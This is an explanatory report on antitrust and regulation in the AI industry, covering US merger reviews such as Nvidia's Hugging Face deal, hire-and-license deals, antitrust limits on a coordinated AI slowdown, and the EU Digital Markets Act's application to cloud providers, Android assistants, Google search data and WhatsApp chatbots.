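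The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The two companies do not sell the same thing, so the government could not rely on adding up their market shares. It would have to show, for example, that Nvidia was likely to make models on Hugging Face's site run worse on AMD's or Google's chips. Nvidia promises to keep the site open to other chip and cloud companies, which would address that concern directly. But the promise would need enforcing for years, and Nvidia might have less reason to keep it if a competitor's chips began to sell well.

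The deal also matters to those who hope open models will reduce concentration, because the main supplier of AI chips would own the site that distributes those models.

As of 29 October the Justice Department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge. The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia, which *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) describes as years long. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, adds that officials have asked whether Nvidia offers customers more of its scarce chips if they also buy its networking equipment. Such bundling could support a stronger case than a high price would, because none of the three Supreme Court decisions protects it directly. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

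Regulators in Europe often struggle to establish that they can review a deal. EU merger rules normally apply only when the companies' sales exceed certain thresholds, but a start-up with few sales can be very valuable to a buyer. Nvidia's 2024 deal to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently, fell below the thresholds. Italy's competition authority, which can call in smaller deals, referred the purchase to the European Commission. The Commission approved it unconditionally that December.

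Nvidia still went to court to contest the Commission's right to review the deal. The EU's highest court had ruled in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that a national authority cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The Run:ai case tests whether a call-in power like Italy's is enough to allow a referral. The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. A victory for Nvidia would not affect its ownership of Run:ai but would make it harder for the Commission to review future acquisitions of small companies.

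### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

Some deals avoid the American filing requirement because nobody formally buys a company. In a hire-and-license deal, a large company hires a start-up's leaders and many of its engineers and pays to license its technology, while the start-up continues under its old owners. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act covers purchases of shares and assets. Hiring employees is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as one either.

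Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept in June and Google with Character.AI in August. Inflection's chief executive went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, and the start-up's former head became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

A large company can use these deals to remove a promising competitor, though there is a decent argument for leaving the deals alone, since engineers should be free to change jobs and investors in a failing start-up may recover some money. Without a filing, the agencies may learn about a deal from the news, but they can still act afterwards. The Justice Department has looked into Nvidia's licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq and its hiring of Groq's engineers. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted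 as a merger, and then cleared it.

Minority investments can also go unreported. Microsoft did not report its investment in OpenAI, saying the investment did not give it control. TechRepublic's *Is Microsoft in Hot Water With The FTC* states that Microsoft should have reported it, but no court has said so. Gaps in the filing rules predate the AI boom. An FTC study counted 616 unreported deals by five large technology companies between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold but did not have to be reported for other reasons.

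### Antitrust as an obstacle to slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that raised the reverse problem, that antitrust law might force AI companies to compete too hard. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he called for rival labs to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development because of safety concerns. Any lab can lawfully slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers and investors to the others, so each may be willing to slow down only if its competitors do too.

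Such an agreement looks legally much like a cartel's agreement to limit production, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court struck down the agreement, holding that a defendant may argue that a restraint promotes competition but not that competition itself is dangerous.

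Paying subscribers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their allegation that the four companies had already coordinated to slow AI development, at subscribers' expense. No court has found that they did. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public statements by several executives in favour of slowing down would not be enough.

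AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and noted that the president sets AI policy. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

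The suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown among four companies would do little to protect them from competition, because developers of open models are already close behind and could use the time to catch up. The leaders would gain a lasting advantage only if something, such as costly licensing rules, also held back everyone else. Ferguson's objection to the combination is therefore stronger than an objection to the exemption alone.

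Existing law may already allow much of the cooperation that safety requires. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies that register a joint research venture with the government face only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they lose an antitrust suit. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although a favourable answer does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

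These routes suit labs that want to share test results, report dangerous incidents or write common standards. They offer much less protection for a promise to delay the next model, so Miller can be right about safety research while Amodei is right that a joint slowdown needs new legal permission. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked its contributors whether current law was enough for a coordinated slowdown. Congress could avoid the question by passing a law that sets a pace for every lab, since obeying a statute is not a private agreement.

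## Rules set in advance: the EU's Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets in advance a fixed list of duties for large technology companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates as gatekeepers. Unlike the plaintiff in an American monopoly case, the Commission does not have to show that a company has monopoly power or that its conduct excluded a rival. Lawmakers drafted the Act before ChatGPT appeared, mainly with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind, so its usefulness for AI depends on how well its duties fit newer services.

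### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

Article 2 lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, operating systems, browsers, messaging services, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models or chips. A company that only sells access to a model therefore falls outside the Act, unless the Commission can show that its product is also one of the listed services.

Under Article 3, the Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets these conditions:

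- It had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the service in at least three member states.
- The service had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company that meets the Act's thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. The company must comply within six months of designation. Google became a gatekeeper in September 2023 for eight services, including Search and Android, and had to comply from 7 March 2024.

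The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds. To do so, it opens a market investigation, which it should try to finish within a year, and weighs factors such as switching costs, network effects and vertical integration. It used this route in April 2024 to add the iPad's operating system to Apple's list. The Commission may also designate a company that does not yet have a strong position but foreseeably will, though such a company takes on fewer duties.

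The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, or up to 20 percent for a repeat offence. The first fines, in April 2025, were far smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Under Article 18, the Commission can order a gatekeeper to sell a business, but only after finding at least three breaches within eight years and showing that the gatekeeper kept or strengthened its position. Structural separation is therefore a last resort under the Act, whereas Ramzanali's draft bill starts with it.

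### The duties that matter for AI

| Article | Duty | Possible effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Do not combine personal data from different services without consent | Limits the pooling of search, video and messaging data to build an assistant |
| 6(2) | Do not use business customers' private data to compete with them | Would stop a cloud company from studying a lab's usage to plan its own models |
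| 6(5) | Do not favour your own products in rankings | Limits how Google can promote its AI services in search results |
| 6(6) and 6(9) | Do not obstruct switching, and let users take their data with them | Makes it easier to leave a cloud or an assistant |
| 6(7) | Give other companies free access to the features of an operating system or virtual assistant that your own services use | Opens phones to rival assistants |
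| 6(11) | Share search data with other search engines on fair terms | Helps chatbots that search the web |

Several of these duties are narrower than their usual names suggest. The ban on self-preferencing covers ranking and the related indexing and crawling, so a cloud company that reserved its scarcest chips for its own lab would probably not break it. The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants, though press accounts of the cloud case often list interoperability among the duties that designation would bring.

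### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

The European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing on 18 November 2025, after several major outages. Two concerned whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, according to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), and the third concerned whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon's AWS and Microsoft Azure Face EU Probe Into Cloud Power* (2025), the Commission thought both "occupy very strong positions".

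Neither service meets the thresholds. Counting end users suits a social network better than a cloud company, which sells mostly to businesses. People who use an app that runs on AWS often don't know they depend on Amazon.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that its preliminary view was that it should designate them anyway. It gives its reasons in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, they seem to have far outspent their competitors, and their customers find it costly to leave. The Commission thinks AI strengthens the case, because AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI is also raising demand for computing, and the two companies appear to keep much of the extra demand within their own ecosystems.

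The mechanism is plausible, since a business may choose a cloud because of the AI model that cloud offers and then face the usual switching costs. But the Commission's announcement gives no figures for how much of the new demand stays with the same provider. Amazon has recently lost worldwide market share and Google has gained it, which suggests that any lock-in has not stopped new spending from going to other providers.

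Microsoft made a related complaint, warning that "ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" would tilt the market (Foo, *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules*). The complaint is self-serving but has some merit, since Google is the most vertically integrated of the three and the new duties would bind only its two larger competitors. The Commission would presumably answer that the Act targets entrenched positions, and that Google's position in cloud computing is weaker and more recent.

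Amazon objected that the EU already regulates cloud computing through the Data Act. The Data Act requires cloud companies of all sizes to help customers switch providers, and from 12 January 2027 it bans switching charges, including egress fees. Customers who use two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of moving data between them. Amazon is largely right that the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act overlap on switching. They overlap much less on Article 6(2) of the Digital Markets Act, which addresses FTC staff's concern that cloud companies can see how customers use a partner's models.

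The Commission has not yet made a final decision. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a draft was ready but that the date could slip. The Commission had still not designated AWS or Azure by 6 December, when *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources expected it to do so. If it acts before the end of the year, the duties will take effect in mid-2027, more than 18 months after the investigation began.

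The companies could also go to court. The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) says that this is the first use of the gatekeeper rules on cloud infrastructure, and that the route around the thresholds may be open to legal challenge. If the Commission lost on that point, the ruling would matter beyond cloud computing, because the same route is the quickest way to bring a fast-growing AI company under the rules.

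The investigation into the duties themselves has received less notice but may matter more to AI labs. The Commission can adjust the existing duties for cloud computing without a new law, and it has about 18 months from the opening of the investigation, until May 2027, to report. Under the current duties, designation would give labs some protection for their data and help with switching, but little protection against high prices or a refusal to supply chips.

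### Opening Android and Google's search data

The European Commission has gone furthest in applying the Act to AI with Google, whose phones and search engine the Act already covered. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted two binding decisions that spell out what Google must do to comply with Articles 6(7) and 6(11). The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes them as specification decisions. They make no finding on whether Google has broken the law, so they carry no fines, but Google could be fined later if it fails to follow them.

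About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have Android devices. The Android decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services lists. Some let a user start an assistant by saying a word or pressing the home button. Others let the assistant read what is on the screen, work in the background or carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering food. Google had kept many of these features almost entirely for Gemini.

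Google must now offer the 11 features free of charge on every manufacturer's Android devices, and they must work as well for a rival as for Gemini. Google may not require users to make a rival their default assistant before it can use the features. When Google adds a function to one of them, competitors must get it at the same time as Google's own services. This last rule matters because assistants change every few months, and a decision limited to the features of July 2026 would soon be out of date.

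The main dispute is over five sensitive features, for which Google may set eligibility conditions on privacy and security. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this as a certification scheme run by the gatekeeper, which gives Google back discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. The Commission has limited that discretion. Google may not add commercial conditions, independent bodies will also certify apps, and each application must receive an answer within four weeks. But Google drafts the terms, and the five features include those that let an assistant operate other apps, which separates an agent from a chatbot. The security concern is real, since a malicious assistant with these powers could read messages or spend money.

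The search-data decision corrects flaws in Google's earlier attempt to comply. Google had offered data since 2024, but it removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data. Hardly anyone took up the offer. Chatbots that search the web now qualify if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or, for newer companies, more than €50 million in investment. Their providers must also pass an independent audit before receiving any data and every year afterwards.

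Recipients will see what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked. To protect privacy, Google must remove names and account details, delete queries with rare terms, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients get the data at least seven days after each search, for at most five years. They may use it to improve their search technology but not to train general-purpose AI models.

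These limits reduce the value of the data. The filtering is more likely to remove rare queries, where Google's scale helps it most, than common ones, which a smaller search engine can most easily learn from its own users. It also removes unusually long queries, and people tend to ask chatbots longer questions than they ask search engines. The data should still help chatbot developers decide which websites to index and trust.

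The price is a form of rate regulation. If C is Google's extra cost of preparing and delivering the data and K is the extra capital it must invest to do so, it may normally collect at most

C + rK

in total, where r is no higher than Google's average cost of capital. The cost of running the search engine itself does not count. The formula shares the usual weakness of rate regulation, since Google supplies the estimates of C and K. The Commission also allows a higher margin in exceptional cases, for example when the recipient is itself as large as a gatekeeper. OpenAI might therefore pay more than a start-up.

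### WhatsApp and ordinary competition law

The EU also has ordinary competition law, which, much like American antitrust, is applied after the conduct has taken place, and it can be very slow. In 2010 the Commission opened a case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. It fined the company in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024. That experience was one of the main reasons the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act.

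A dispute over WhatsApp shows that older competition law can sometimes work faster than the Digital Markets Act. In October 2025 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed the service's terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from 15 January 2026, while keeping its own assistant, Meta AI. Italy's competition authority extended an existing investigation to the new terms in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in December, before the ban took full effect. This was an interim measure, a temporary order that an authority can issue when it sees a likely violation and a risk of serious harm that could not be repaired by the time of a final decision.

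The Commission opened its own case on 4 December 2025 and told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures. It had used this power only once in the previous two decades, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In March Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year and charge them a fee for each message.

That fee resembles the price squeeze in the earlier example, because Meta AI's payment would stay within Meta. EU law is more favourable to a rival here than American law. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's highest court held that a price squeeze can be illegal even if the dominant company had no duty to supply its competitors. The US Supreme Court reasoned the opposite way in *linkLine*.

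WhatsApp has been a designated service under the Digital Markets Act since 2023, but the Act did little to help the chatbots. Article 7 requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other messaging apps. Article 6(12) requires fair terms of access for businesses, but it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Lawmakers had not foreseen that a messaging app would become a way to distribute AI. A general ban on abusing a dominant position can cover conduct that lawmakers did not foresee.

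The dates below run from the first formal step on the AI issue to a duty that competitors can use.

| Case | First step | Decision | Duty takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Italian interim order | November 2025 | December 2025 | At once | About 1 month |
| Google search data | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | About 12 months |
| Android features for AI | January 2026 | July 2026 | August 2027 at the latest | About 18 months |
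| AWS and Azure | November 2025 | Pending on 6 December 2026 | Six months after designation | At least 18 months |

One part of the Android decision, the ability to call several assistants by voice on the same phone, can wait until August 2028.

The Commission finished its Google proceedings eleven days ahead of the six-month target reported in Digital Watch's *The EU Commission opens DMA proceedings on Google interoperability and search data*. All of these cases compare well in speed with the American search case, which is still on appeal after six years. But Google's duties under Articles 6(7) and 6(11) had formally applied since March 2024, and rival assistants will have waited more than three years from that date for equal access to Android. That is long enough for users to settle on Gemini. The Act avoids the time an American court spends deciding whether a company is liable, but negotiations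 over what compliance means took up much of the time saved.

An interim order is quick because it preserves an existing situation. Such an order suited the WhatsApp case, where the chatbots were already running and Meta wanted to remove them, but it would have been a poor way to design 11 technical interfaces.

### The AI labs outside the Act

The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to the public on very large services. That designation imposes none of the duties described here. The two laws are easy to confuse because both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025.

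The Digital Markets Act could cover ChatGPT as a search engine or as a virtual assistant, a category that includes software that answers requests by giving access to other services. But designation based on user numbers is slow for a new product, because the product must meet the threshold for three years. If 2025 is the first year in which ChatGPT's search function had enough users, the third year ends in December 2027. Allowing for notification, designation and the compliance period, the duties would apply from late 2028. An investigation on qualitative grounds could be perhaps a year quicker.

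Designation would still leave the model itself uncovered, because none of the ten categories clearly describes an API. If a lab gave its own applications early access to a better model, the developers who depend on its API would have to use ordinary competition law and prove that the lab was dominant. They would probably fail, because there are about four companies at the frontier.

The Act required the Commission to review it by 3 May 2026. In its consultation for that review, in the summer of 2025, the Commission asked how the Act should deal with AI. The Commission can update existing duties by itself, but adding AI models to the list of services would take a new law. The original Act took almost two years to pass, and the first gatekeepers did not have to comply until more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

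There is a reasonable case for leaving the labs out for now. Competition is stronger among models than in cloud computing or phone software, and OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from the duties placed on Google. Leaving them out would be harder to defend if a chatbot became the main way people reach shops, news and other software, because it would then hold the kind of position the Act exists to regulate.

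### Delayed products and American retaliation

Gatekeepers argue that the Act makes European users wait for new features. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Act's interoperability rules. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after most American users could get them. In 2025, Apple also delayed live translation through its earphones in the EU by about three months. The Commission replies that the Act does not require companies to lower their privacy or security standards. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's 2024 announcement as an admission that the features would disable competition.

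Her inference was too quick, since building an interface that outsiders can use safely does take extra work. But companies decide how long to hold a product back, and they can use customers' annoyance at a delay to lobby against the law. The July decision on Android could create a similar incentive. Google must give rivals new functions as soon as its own services get them, so it may launch some functions later in Europe than elsewhere. A few months' delay seems tolerable if users gain a real choice of assistants, though no one can measure that gain until the features open in 2027.

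The threat from the US government is harder to assess. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including the French AI lab Mistral. The Commission answers that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that the Act applies to companies of every nationality. The Act's text is neutral on nationality, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a gatekeeper. But five of the seven companies first designated are American, and a sixth, the Dutch site Booking, has an American parent.

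Chip limits would do particular damage because European start-ups, which the Act is meant to help, train their models on American processors. The Commission adopted the Google decisions in July 2026 despite the threats.
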